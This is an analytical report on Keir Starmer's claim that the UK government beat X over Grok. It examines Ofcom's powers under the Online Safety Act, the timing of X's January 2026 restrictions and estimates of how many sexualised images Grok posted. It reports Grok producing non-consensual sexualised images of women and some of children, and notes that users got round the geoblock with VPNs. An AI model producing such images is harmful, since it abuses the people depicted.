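# Keir Starmer's claim to have won against Grok, and the case for regulating all AI chatbots

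## What Starmer said on 16 February 2026, and the background

On 16 February 2026 Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, said that his government had taken on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and won. In the weeks before, people had used Grok on Musk's social network X to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. British ministers threatened X with action, and X announced restrictions. Starmer now wanted to take on all AI chatbots in the same way, and later in 2026 Parliament gave ministers a power to try to do so.

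### The remark and its setting

*UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry* (Daily Sabah, 2026) quotes Starmer as saying, "We went into battle, we made the necessary steps, we threatened action ..." He went on, "But we've got to do it with all AI bots", and added that the government would. *We will do battle with AI chatbots as we did with Grok*, by Kleinman, Goldsmith and Keenan for the BBC, quotes less of the same remark, keeping "won", "battle" and "all AI bots".

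Starmer spent part of that Monday at St Mary's, a riverside church in Putney, south-west London. According to *Prime Minister Comes to Putney to Announce Online Safety Plans* (2026), a local news report, he met schoolchildren, took their questions and talked with parents. The constituency's MP, Fleur Anderson, was with him. Her article *Prime Minister announces new online safety measures in Putney visit* lists the other guests as Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Georgia Gould, the schools minister.

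Starmer was speaking at an event about children and the internet, with chatbots as one part of it. The Independent's *Starmer pledges to act in ‘months not years’ to protect children* (2026) reports that a 17-year-old asked him whether giving young people the vote could be "incompatible" with an age limit on social media, where most of them get their news. Starmer replied that the government must not cut off "sensible, good access" to news. On chatbots, he told the audience that technology moves too quickly for legislation to keep up, according to Ziady's CNN report, *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*.

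The UK government had announced the policy the day before in a press release, *PM: “No platform gets a free pass”*. Starmer's quotation in the release is milder than his remarks on the Monday, when he spoke of a battle and a victory. He wrote only that the action on Grok had "sent a clear message". Daily Sabah and DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) both attribute to Starmer a passage about a crackdown on "vile illegal content" that comes from the release's unsigned text. The detailed promise about chatbot providers is therefore the government's, not a quotation from Starmer.

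Starmer repeated the claim in June 2026, when he backed Jess Asato, a Labour MP who was suing xAI over fake images of her in a bikini. Vibe 107.6's *Starmer backs Labour MP Jess Asato suing Elon Musk's xAI over deepfakes* quoted him as saying of the January dispute, "We won that." Some commentators had already agreed with him. On the day of the Putney visit, Eaton (2026) wrote in *Starmer’s war with Big Tech* that Musk had "blinked first".

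### Grok, X and the pictures

xAI launched Grok in November 2023. Like ChatGPT, it answers typed questions in ordinary language, and it can also make and edit images. Since February 2026 xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. X, formerly Twitter, has a different legal provider in the UK, X Internet Unlimited Company, and British regulators deal with the two companies separately.

People reach Grok in two main ways. On X, a user can put a request to Grok's account under somebody's post, and the answer appears as a public reply in the thread. Standalone Grok is the same chatbot on its own website and app, where the exchange is usually between one user and the bot. When a minister or a journalist says that "Grok" did something or stopped doing something, it matters which of these they mean, because British law treats the two differently and so did X's restrictions.

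xAI added image editing in March 2025. The user supplies a photograph, describes a change and gets the altered picture back. By May some people were using this to undress women in photographs, and in late December 2025 it became a craze on X. It took no skill at all. Someone would reply to a woman's photograph with a request to put her in a bikini, and the Grok account would post the result underneath, where the woman herself and everyone who followed her could find it.

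Bikini pictures were among the milder images. The University of Oxford's *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse* (2026), a comment by its academics, describes pictures of women bound, gagged or bloodied, and sexual images of children as young as eleven. Island FM's *Get a grip on Grok, Starmer tells X* reported in January that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that searches for child sexual abuse material online, had found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that Grok had made.

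The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41 per cent of the images Grok posted over a few days, or 1.8 million posts, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women, and called this figure conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, used a statistical model to estimate 65 per cent, or just over three million, counting men and children as well as women. Both estimates imply a total of about four and a half million posts, so they must differ mostly because of what each counted and how. Neither estimate measures the number of crimes, because a picture can be sexualised without meeting the legal definition of an intimate image. Ofcom, the regulator, has written throughout of material that "may amount to" an offence.

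### The Online Safety Act and Ofcom

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires some kinds of online service to assess how their users, especially children, could come to harm, and to reduce that risk. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) sets out which services these are. User-to-user services let people share content with each other, as a social network does. Search services let people search more than one website or database. The Act also covers services that publish pornography, which must use effective age checks to keep children out. X is a user-to-user service, and an AI-generated picture that a user shares there has the same status as any other post.

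Providers of user-to-user services have had illegal content duties under the Act since 17 March 2025. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), a provider must assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate measures to stop people encountering the most serious kinds, and take such content down swiftly once it knows about it. The most serious kinds include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether or not a machine made it, and intimate image abuse (sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of somebody without consent, including a faked image). Creating such an image, or asking for one, is a separate, newer offence that took effect on 6 February 2026, after the worst of the Grok episode and ten days before Starmer's remark.

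Ofcom, an independent body, enforces all this. Its *Online safety rules* (2023) describes the job as making sure that sites and apps meet their duties to protect users. Ofcom does not order companies to delete particular posts. When Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation into X on 12 January, it explained that its task is to judge whether a company has taken appropriate steps. If the company has not, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing failure, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures, which make payment firms or advertisers withdraw from a service or make internet providers block it.

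These powers belong to Ofcom and the courts. Starmer said "we threatened action", but a prime minister cannot fine X or block it under the Act. He can press Ofcom to hurry and ask Parliament to change the law. When X said in mid-January that it had restricted the Grok account, Ofcom called this "a welcome development" and continued its investigation. It had made no finding by 16 February, and in early December 2026 it still listed the case as open.

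### Three statements in one remark

Starmer made three claims, which need different kinds of evidence: that the government threatened action, that the threat succeeded, and that the government must do the same with all chatbots.

Starmer threatened X in January, telling Labour MPs, "If X cannot control Grok, we will," according to Roch Valley Radio's *Starmer threatens to control Grok*.

For Starmer to have won, X must have changed Grok in the way the government wanted, and must have done so because of the government. Starmer and his officials described the result in three different ways within two days. On the Monday, he said he had won the battle "in relation to Grok", without specifying what had changed. The press release said government action had "led to the function being removed", but not which function, or whether it had been removed from standalone Grok as well as from X. *Giving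 children the space to grow*, Starmer's newsletter post of 15 February, was the most definite. It said the government had made sure X fixed Grok "so it could no longer make non-consensual images". This is the only one of the three claims that a single counterexample could refute. It also goes further than X's own announcement as Ofcom summarised it, which concerned the Grok account on X and intimate images of people.

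The release describes the government moving to "call out" the images and the removal following, which implies that one caused the other. Other accounts from the same two days describe wider pressure on X. Ziady's report says the UK joined a global outcry that was already under way. Booth (2026), in *Starmer to extend online safety rules to AI chatbots after Grok scandal*, wrote that X made its change after "public outrage" and that ministers were emboldened by it. The New York Times reported that governments in India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, as had Britain's. The British threats may have made a difference, but X was under pressure from several directions, and the order of events alone cannot show which of them mattered.

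The statement about "all AI bots" is a proposal, and "do it" refers to a different method from the one used with X. The government had pressured X over one function, when the regulator already had a law it could use against the company. It now planned to change the law for all chatbot companies rather than threaten the others one by one.

### What "all AI bots" meant in the release

In the release, the government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties" or face the consequences. Under these duties, which already applied to social networks, a provider would have to assess the risk that its chatbot produces illegal material and take proportionate steps to prevent that. Many chatbots had no such obligation. Two weeks earlier, Ofcom (2026) had explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only with its own user, does not search the web and cannot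 produce pornography. The Independent reported that the government meant to cover those one-to-one conversations. Although ministers launched the rule at a children's event, Kendall told Times Radio that it would stop illegal content from chatbots "for anyone, adults too".

However, the rule covered only illegal content. Daily Sabah and DW reported that chatbot companies would have to prevent "illegal or harmful" output, which is broader than anything in the release. Separate duties in the Act cover material that is legal but may harm children. On that day the government proposed to consult on restricting children's use of chatbots, but it did not propose extending those duties to them.

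The release's main text also differs from its notes to editors. According to the main text, the government will force all providers to comply. According to the notes, it is tabling an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, "to allow the government to require" compliance from chatbots outside the Act. The amendment would not oblige any chatbot company to do anything until the government used that power. Starmer's newsletter post, which promises to put providers "firmly in scope", does not mention this extra step. Booth reported that the change could come within weeks and that the loophole had been known about for more than two years.

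### The rest of the announcement

Most of what the government announced that day had nothing to do with Grok. The largest announcement was a three-month consultation on children's use of social media, due to open in March. It would cover a minimum age, limits on features such as infinite scrolling, children's use of AI chatbots, and their use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get round age checks by disguising a user's location. Ministers wanted new powers in another bill, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, to act on the results quickly through secondary legislation. Ministers make these regulations under an existing Act, so each change would need a vote in the House of Commons but not a new Act. Kendall told the BBC that the Online Safety Act had taken too long, becoming law six years after discussion of it began with a government paper in 2017.

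The announcement also covered the data of children who have died. Ellen Roome's son Jools died in 2022, aged 14. She believes he died after an internet challenge went wrong, but she has never been able to get the data that might prove it. Under the rules at the time, a coroner or the police had twelve months to request such data, and bereaved parents said that companies had often deleted it by then. According to Kleinman and colleagues, the plan was for coroners to notify Ofcom of the death of every child aged 5 to 18, and companies would have to preserve the child's data within five days if it might be relevant to the cause. The government also proposed to consult on how to stop children sending or receiving nude images, and launched an advice campaign for parents.

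A separate measure, much closer to the Grok affair, would require tech companies to remove abusive intimate images within 48 hours of a report. According to Fleur Anderson, it was announced after the Putney visit.

The social media plans made the fastest public progress. On 15 June 2026, Starmer confirmed that the government would legislate to ban under-16s from social media, and a week later he announced his resignation (Law, 2026, *Is a Social Media Ban for Under 16s a Panacea*). The ban was to follow Australia's model, and Starmer conceded that some teenagers would find a way around it but said, "I do believe we can enforce it" (PBS, *UK bans children younger than 16 from using social media apps*).

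## The threats made against X in January 2026

The formal pressure on X began on Monday 5 January, when Ofcom contacted the company and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X replied by the deadline. xAI also replied that Friday, and Ofcom sent it urgent follow-up questions about Grok. On 12 January, after what it called an "expedited assessment", Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X alone. It was still working out whether xAI might have broken any duties under the Online Safety Act.

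X first responded publicly by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as quoted by Hodge (2026) in *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. This warning put the blame on users and left the tool unchanged. X then limited image-making to paying subscribers, which Downing Street called "insulting". By the weekend Kendall, the technology secretary, had said that the government would back Ofcom if it decided to block X in the UK, according to Newswav's *US official warns UK against ‘Russia-style’ ban on X over AI-generated images*.

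Most of the threats came on Monday 12 January. Ofcom announced its investigation in the morning. Kendall later told the House of Commons that X could choose to act before the investigation ended, and that if it did not, the government would support Ofcom in using its full powers. In the evening Starmer told Labour MPs that if X could not control Grok, the government would. He promised to "do it fast", and said that companies which profit from harm and abuse "lose the right to self-regulate" (Eaton, 2026, *Why Keir Starmer has gone to war with Elon Musk*).

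The illegal content duties had already applied to X for almost ten months, so it was not regulating itself. Nobody in government had the power to take over Grok. The closest power in the Act lets Ofcom order a company, at the end of an investigation, to change how its service works for people in the UK.

Two days later, at Prime Minister's Questions, the Labour MP Emily Darlington said that, if reports were correct, Musk had "climbed down today under pressure from this Government". Starmer was more careful. He said he had learned that morning that X was acting "to ensure full compliance with UK law", and added, "If so, that is welcome, but we are not going to back down", according to the official record in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Holyrood's *X acting to comply with UK law, says Keir Starmer* (2026) reported his spokesperson as saying that Starmer and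 X had not been in contact, and that the remark reflected "some indication that X has taken action". The spokesperson ruled out only contact with Starmer himself, so other people in government may have been talking to X. But Starmer was passing on second-hand news, and X announced its new restrictions on Grok after he had spoken.

### Fines

Ofcom cannot fine a company as soon as it suspects a breach. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it has to go through these steps:

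1. Ofcom gathers evidence.
2. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke a duty, it can issue a provisional notice of contravention, which names the duty, gives reasons and states any fine that Ofcom proposes.
3. The company has a set period to reply, with evidence of its own.
4. If Ofcom is still satisfied that there was a breach, it can issue a final ruling, called a confirmation decision. This can order the company to take particular steps, to pay a fine, or both.

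The company can appeal, and it has at least 28 days to pay. If it ignores an order about child sexual abuse material, it commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

Pictures on X do not by themselves prove that the company breached the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) explains that the Act is about a provider's systems and processes, and that illegal content can appear on a service whose provider has met its duties. So Ofcom had to establish what X had done beforehand, including whether it had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service.

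In her *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026), Kendall said that the investigation "must not take months and months" and that she expected Ofcom to publish a timeline. Ofcom called the case a matter of the highest priority but gave no timeline, and its record with simpler cases suggests it would need months at least. It opened an investigation into First Time Videos, which runs two pornography sites, on 10 June 2025 and issued a provisional notice more than nine months later, on 30 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued provisional notice of contravention to First Time Videos*. It took about six months to reach the same stage with another site, Fapello. Both cases were about whether a site checked its visitors' ages, and in both, the company could still reply to the provisional notice before Ofcom made a final decision.

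The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue* defines that revenue as all the revenue, from anywhere in the world, that arises in connection with the relevant parts of a regulated service. There is no published figure for X on exactly that basis. The closest is the combined 2025 revenue of X and xAI, which SpaceX put at $3.201 billion in a stock market filing some months after these events, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*.

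If Ofcom used 2025 as its year and counted all of that money, the maximum fine would be ten per cent of it, or $320 million. That is about £240 million at the rate in Hodge's article, which converts £18 million to $24 million. This is probably too high, because the total includes xAI's own income, such as what people pay for standalone Grok, some of which may be unrelated to X as a regulated service. Each $1 billion that Ofcom left out would lower the maximum by $100 million, or £75 million. The £18 million figure would apply only if X's relevant revenue were below about $240 million, which is unlikely.

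Ofcom had never fined anybody on that scale under the Act. By 12 January it had issued six fines, including its first £1 million fine. In *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*, the law firm Slaughter and May lists the factors Ofcom considers, including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how much harm it did, whether it was deliberate or reckless, and how far the company cooperated. Collecting the money could be difficult. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, expected penalties to test how much power Ofcom has over companies based in the United States, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026).

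A fine was therefore a credible threat, but it would be slow to arrive. X could not rule one out by changing Grok, because Ofcom can fine a company for a failure that has already ended. Stopping early would only help to reduce the amount.

### Blocking X

The other threat, which Kendall repeated in the Commons, was to cut X off through business disruption measures. The milder of the two kinds is a service restriction order, which can apply to search engines, payment firms and advertisers. An access restriction order impedes access to the site itself and can apply to internet providers and app stores. A court can grant one only if the milder order has failed to prevent significant harm or would be unlikely to prevent it. In both cases the court must find the order proportionate and consider the rights of the site's British users as well as the company's. According to Kendall, X had 19 million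 users in the UK.

Ofcom would normally go to court after a company had defied a final decision. But if the risk of harm is serious enough, the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets it apply without first issuing even a provisional notice. Ofcom can also seek an interim order, for which it needs to show only that the company is probably breaking its duties, that the harm is too serious to wait for proof, and that a full application would have reasonable prospects of success. In principle, then, a judge could have restricted X in January.

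Ofcom probably would not have asked for this so soon. When it opened the investigation, it described such orders as "a significant regulatory intervention" because of their effect on the information available to people in the UK. It also mentioned the case of an online suicide forum. Ofcom had told the forum's provider that it was ready to go to court swiftly, but only after issuing a provisional decision and giving the provider time to reply. If Ofcom meant to take those steps with a suicide forum, it would probably have taken them with a social network used by millions of people, including ministers.

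Even so, the threat of a block gave X the best reason of anything Ofcom could do to change Grok immediately. A full order requires a failure that is still going on, and an interim order requires one that is probably going on, so a company that fixes the problem removes the grounds for either. Fixing Grok could not spare X a fine for failures in December, but it could make a block in February very hard to justify.

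Ministers had no say in this. The Act's sections on these orders mention the secretary of state only to require Ofcom to inform her once a court has made one. When Kendall and Starmer talked about blocking X, they were promising to support someone else's decision.

Some MPs doubted that the law would work against Grok. Hodge reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, wrote to Kendall because she was concerned that the Act does not explicitly cover generative AI. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, spoke of a "real fear that there is a gap in the regulation". Simmons & Simmons thought that Grok was clearly covered where it formed part of X, since other users could see its output there. The threats had a stronger legal basis against X than against xAI and standalone Grok.

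### What ministers could do themselves

Ministers controlled when the new offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image would take effect. Parliament had passed it in 2025, but the government had not brought it into force by the time of the Grok affair. Critics accused the government of delaying, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*.

On 12 January Kendall told MPs that the offence would come into force "this week". That Thursday a justice minister, Alex Davies-Jones, signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which instead set the date as 6 February, 25 days after Kendall's statement. Creating such a picture was not an offence under this law until then.

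The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it an offence to intentionally create an image that looks like a photograph or film of somebody else in an intimate state without that person's consent, unless the creator reasonably believes they consent. Kendall said that images of people in their underwear count. Asking for such an image is a separate offence, whether or not anyone makes it. So somebody who publicly asks the Grok account to undress a woman would seem to commit a crime even if Grok refuses. Having a reasonable excuse is a defence, and the maximum sentence is currently six months in prison. The offence covers only images that appear to show adults, because other laws deal with sexual images of children.

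This was a weak threat to X because it was aimed at the people who used Grok, whom X was already blaming. Kendall also promised to make creating these images a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, which would oblige platforms to act against it in advance. That change had not yet been made in January, and as Simmons & Simmons pointed out, Ofcom's investigation could cover how the images spread on X but not how people had used Grok to make them.

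Kendall also said the government would use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban companies from supplying "nudification" tools, meaning software designed to create intimate images of people without their consent. The bill was still going through Parliament, so the ban could not take effect quickly. It was also unclear whether the ban would apply to Grok, because xAI built it as a general chatbot, even though people can use it to undress a woman in a photograph. James Clark, a lawyer quoted by Hodge, thought the law needed to target "tools such as Grok" but warned that rushing it could stifle innovation.

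The government could also have stopped using X that same afternoon. Downing Street said that "all options are on the table", according to Roch Valley Radio, and Starmer had not posted there since 8 January. Although the government was threatening to help block X, Kendall told MPs that it would stay on the network for the time being, because so many people in the UK got their news there and ministers needed to be heard.

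### The replies from Musk and Washington

Musk said that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". City AM's *Trump official warns UK on ‘Russia-style’ X ban after Grok row* reports that he also asked on X, "Why is the UK government so fascist?" He posted a picture of Starmer in a bikini. When ITV News asked X for a statement, the company replied only "Legacy media lies".

STV News' *'X is acting to ensure full compliance with UK law', PM says* reports a fuller answer that Musk gave on 14 January. He said he was not aware of any naked images of children made by Grok, saying there were "Literally zero." He also said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that if it did something unexpected, the cause might be "adversarial hacking" of its prompts. But users had not needed to hack anything to get bikini pictures from Grok in December. His denial is also hard to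 reconcile with the Internet Watch Foundation's report of criminal images of children, some of them topless, and it did not address the pictures of adult women, which most of the complaints were about.

The censorship charge is stronger against blocking X than against the investigation. Ofcom was not telling X which posts to remove, and the Act does not require a platform to restrict what people in other countries see. Blocking X would have cut off a large amount of lawful speech because of one feature. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, made roughly this distinction when he called the pictures "horrible in every way" and the idea of banning X "frankly appalling". Eaton cites polling in which 96 per cent of people said that AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of adults, and 97 per cent said the same about children. Someone could agree with both statements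 and still oppose a ban, as Farage did.

American politicians also objected mainly to a ban. On 9 January Anna Paulina Luna, a member of Congress, warned Starmer to reconsider "or there will be consequences", and called the affair a political war against Musk and free speech, according to The London Economic. Two days later Sarah Rogers, an under-secretary at the US State Department, accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style X ban". On 13 January she told GB News that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech", and that America would wait to see what Ofcom did, as quoted in Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation*. The State Department was considering, among other options, stopping British officials from travelling to the United States, according to a Telegraph report cited in Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban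 of Musk’s X*.

These warnings were as vague as Starmer's own and came from an official and a member of Congress, not from President Trump. But Musk had dined with Trump about a week earlier, and Starmer had spent a year trying to stay on good terms with the president. Blocking X was the British threat that could have hurt the company fastest and the one most likely to bring American retaliation. X announced its restrictions the day after the Rogers interview, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation.

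## What X changed, why, and whether it worked

X restricted Grok twice in January. First, the Grok account began telling people without a subscription that they needed one to make or edit pictures, which X had previously let them do for free up to a daily limit. Christopher, in *Elon Musk's Grok bot restricts sexual image generation after global outcry*, dates this to Thursday 8 January. Other reports give the 9th, probably because of the time difference. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that anyone could still make pictures for free in the standalone Grok app. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that the paywall "likely won't cut it with regulators", since anyone who paid for a month could carry on.

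X announced the second restriction on the night of Wednesday 14 January, in a statement that Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, reproduces. X said that:

- the Grok account would no longer let anyone, paying or not, edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis"
- only paying subscribers could now use the Grok account to create or edit images of any kind
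- X would "geoblock", meaning block according to the user's location, the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", both through the Grok account and "in Grok in X".

"Grok in X" seems to mean a private tab inside the social network, where only the person who asks sees the answer. The geoblock covers more than the ban on editing, although a column in The Verge called it "a strange point to make" because X had just said that nobody anywhere could edit images in this way. The ban applies to photographs that people give to the public account, while the geoblock also applies to the private tab and to pictures that Grok makes from a typed description. If this reading is right, somebody in a country where such pictures are legal could still make them in the tab. Neither measure applied to standalone Grok.

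X did not list the countries the geoblock covered. In Britain, sharing a faked intimate image was already a crime but making one was not yet, so on 14 January it was debatable whether the geoblock applied there. X seems to have applied it in Britain, though Newswav (2026) pointed out that some people could still get round it with a VPN.

The government's later claim to have had "the function" removed is fair if "the function" means undressing people in photographs, in public, through the Grok account. The claim is wrong if it refers to image editing, which subscribers kept, or includes standalone Grok, for which X had announced no changes. Bloomberg's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), was also too broad, although the text made clear that the changes applied to users on X. Starmer was more careful on 15 January, when he welcomed the news that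 X was acting to comply with the law and added that "it must happen immediately". Unnamed Downing Street sources, however, were already calling the change a "vindication" of his tough stance.

### Why X acted

The order of events rules out some explanations. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed on the Sunday, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. By then the paywall was already up, so the two blocks cannot have caused it. (The Associated Press later told it the other way round: Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, describes the paywall as a response to the bans and to investigations elsewhere.)

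Several governments were pressing X before the paywall. Ofcom had given it until 9 January to explain itself. India's IT ministry had threatened to remove X's legal immunity for what its users post unless it promptly described what it was doing about illegal content, according to *The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem* (2026), a running news file on the affair. On 8 January, the day the paywall began, the European Commission ordered X to preserve all its internal documents and data about Grok. Britain has no better claim to credit for the paywall than India or the EU, and is unlikely to want it, since Downing Street called the paywall insulting.

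The restriction of 14 January is the one Starmer says he won. Some hours before X's statement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) is timestamped 17:50 London time. But at 15:43 that afternoon, *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) said that X had reportedly already stopped Grok from undressing real people, for both free and paying users. Peters adds that the Telegraph had reported the same changes on Tuesday the 13th. California therefore did not prompt the change, unless X knew about Bonta's announcement in advance.

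But California's investigation of X's sister company may have led X to widen the restriction. Figueiredo and Brandstätter understood the change to affect users in the UK and the EU, whereas the editing ban X announced that night applied to all users. If they were right, X extended a European restriction worldwide within hours, on the day the investigation began. Also that day, 28 civil society groups published letters urging Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

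The British threats fit the timing better than anything else that happened before the Tuesday. Ofcom opened its investigation and Starmer promised to control Grok on the Monday, and Grok was refusing requests a day later. The wording of the geoblock also fits British pressure. Kendall had just told MPs that creating these pictures would become a crime that week, and X promised to block them where they were illegal. Malaysia had gone further than Britain by blocking Grok altogether, but it did not get a complete fix any sooner. On 15 January its communications minister said that X's measures were "not done in totality" and that the block would stay until they were, according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026).

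The timing doesn't show whether British or EU pressure worked, however, because the change seems to have reached both places at once. The Commission had also shown that it would punish X, announcing a fine in December equivalent to about $140 million for breaches of transparency rules unrelated to Grok. The short gap between Monday's threats and Tuesday's refusals may be evidence against Britain's influence as well as for it. X's engineers could have written a filter overnight, but they could also have started on it the previous week, when X was answering Ofcom and the paywall had failed to calm anybody down.

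Peters cites a BBC report in which Starmer's official spokesperson based the government's "qualified welcome" on media reports that X had acted. If X had been giving way to the British government in particular, it would probably have told the government directly. This is a reason to doubt that X and Downing Street struck a deal, though the threats could still have frightened X into acting without one.

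X has never publicly credited Britain, and its January statement did not mention any government. In November 2026 SpaceX Super Intelligence, as xAI is now called, told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That claim is hard to reconcile with how the craze began. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), the New York Times investigation behind one of the estimates given earlier, reports that interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of himself in a bikini. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that the network had just had its highest engagement ever. He did not mention the pictures, but X plainly had a commercial reason to leave Grok as it was, and it waited another eight days before announcing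 the broader restrictions.

Outside pressure very probably caused the change, and Britain was one source of that pressure. Social Media Today, a trade publication, attributes the change to the threat of "various regional bans". Andrea Simon of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, a British campaign group, credited victims, campaigners and "a show of strength from governments". Most likely, X faced demands from several places at once and made one set of changes to answer them all. In that case, it might well have done the same without Starmer, but a little later or in fewer countries.

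Documents could settle this. X's internal messages from 8 to 14 January would show which governments its managers were worried about when they decided. Its software records would show when the block took effect in each country, and so whether Britain came first. Letters between X and British officials would show whether the company offered the change in response to a threat. The internal papers should still exist, because the Commission ordered X to keep them, and some may become public in the American lawsuits, including those that Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026. Financial filings are less useful. SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them about Grok, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The legal risk was expensive by then, but the total does not show which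 country mattered in January.

### What other governments did next

Some governments were satisfied fairly quickly. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks in January, and Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Indonesia did too. India said X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after its complaints.

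Officials outside Britain continued to pursue X after its statement. Two days later, California sent a cease-and-desist letter ordering it to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January, and in February French authorities raided the company's offices in France over the deepfakes and other matters. Thirty-five American attorneys general wrote to xAI, accepting that its measures "appear to have reduced the volume of this content" but demanding assurances that these would last, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. A month before Starmer declared victory, most of these officials were treating the same announcement as a promise that still needed to be checked.

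### How many pictures Grok made before the change

There are four counts of what the Grok account posted at the height of the craze. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, made the earliest. It collected 20,000 of Grok's images, had a Google AI model sort them, and checked 100 by hand (Bouchaud, *Grok Unleashed*, 2026). Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, followed the account for 24 hours (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026). TechSpot dates her count to 5 and 6 January and reports that the other leading sites for such pictures together averaged 79 an hour. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate made the other two counts, both of which are estimates. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's figures.

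| Who counted | Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh (TechSpot) | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Images the Grok account posted in that time | About 6,700 an hour sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, scaled up to 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised images of women |
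| Center for Countering Digital Hate (The Decoder) | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000, scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or 3.0 million, sexualised images of anyone |

The estimates are closer than they look. The New York Times figure averages about 8,300 images an hour over nine days, and the Center's averages about 11,400 over eleven days. Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour is lower, but she measured only one day. The Center's figure is the highest partly because the Center counted any picture of somebody in swimwear or underwear as sexualised.

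Sampling error explains very little of these differences. With a random sample of 20,000, the Center's 65 per cent should be accurate to within about one percentage point, provided its software classified the pictures correctly. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images that seemed to show children is much less precise, because it was scaled up from only 101 in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics, which used a different definition, manually examined the images in its sample that seemed to show people of 18 or under. It found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young.

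Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether the people in the pictures had consented. Some people surely asked Grok for bikini pictures of themselves. But AI Forensics also looked at 50,000 posts that called on Grok for any purpose, nearly all of which were replies. In 97.5 per cent of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Only 6 per cent of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

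Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a fourteenfold increase. These counts cover only what the Grok account posted in public. Nobody outside the company could count the images people made privately in standalone Grok, so there is no baseline for private use.

### Whether the restrictions worked on X

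Conger and colleagues found that the paywall alone significantly reduced the number of images. Virginia's attorney general disputes that the paywall was a safeguard, alleging in the state's lawsuit that it "simply made that generation profitable". Both could be right, because fewer people made the pictures and those who did were paying X.

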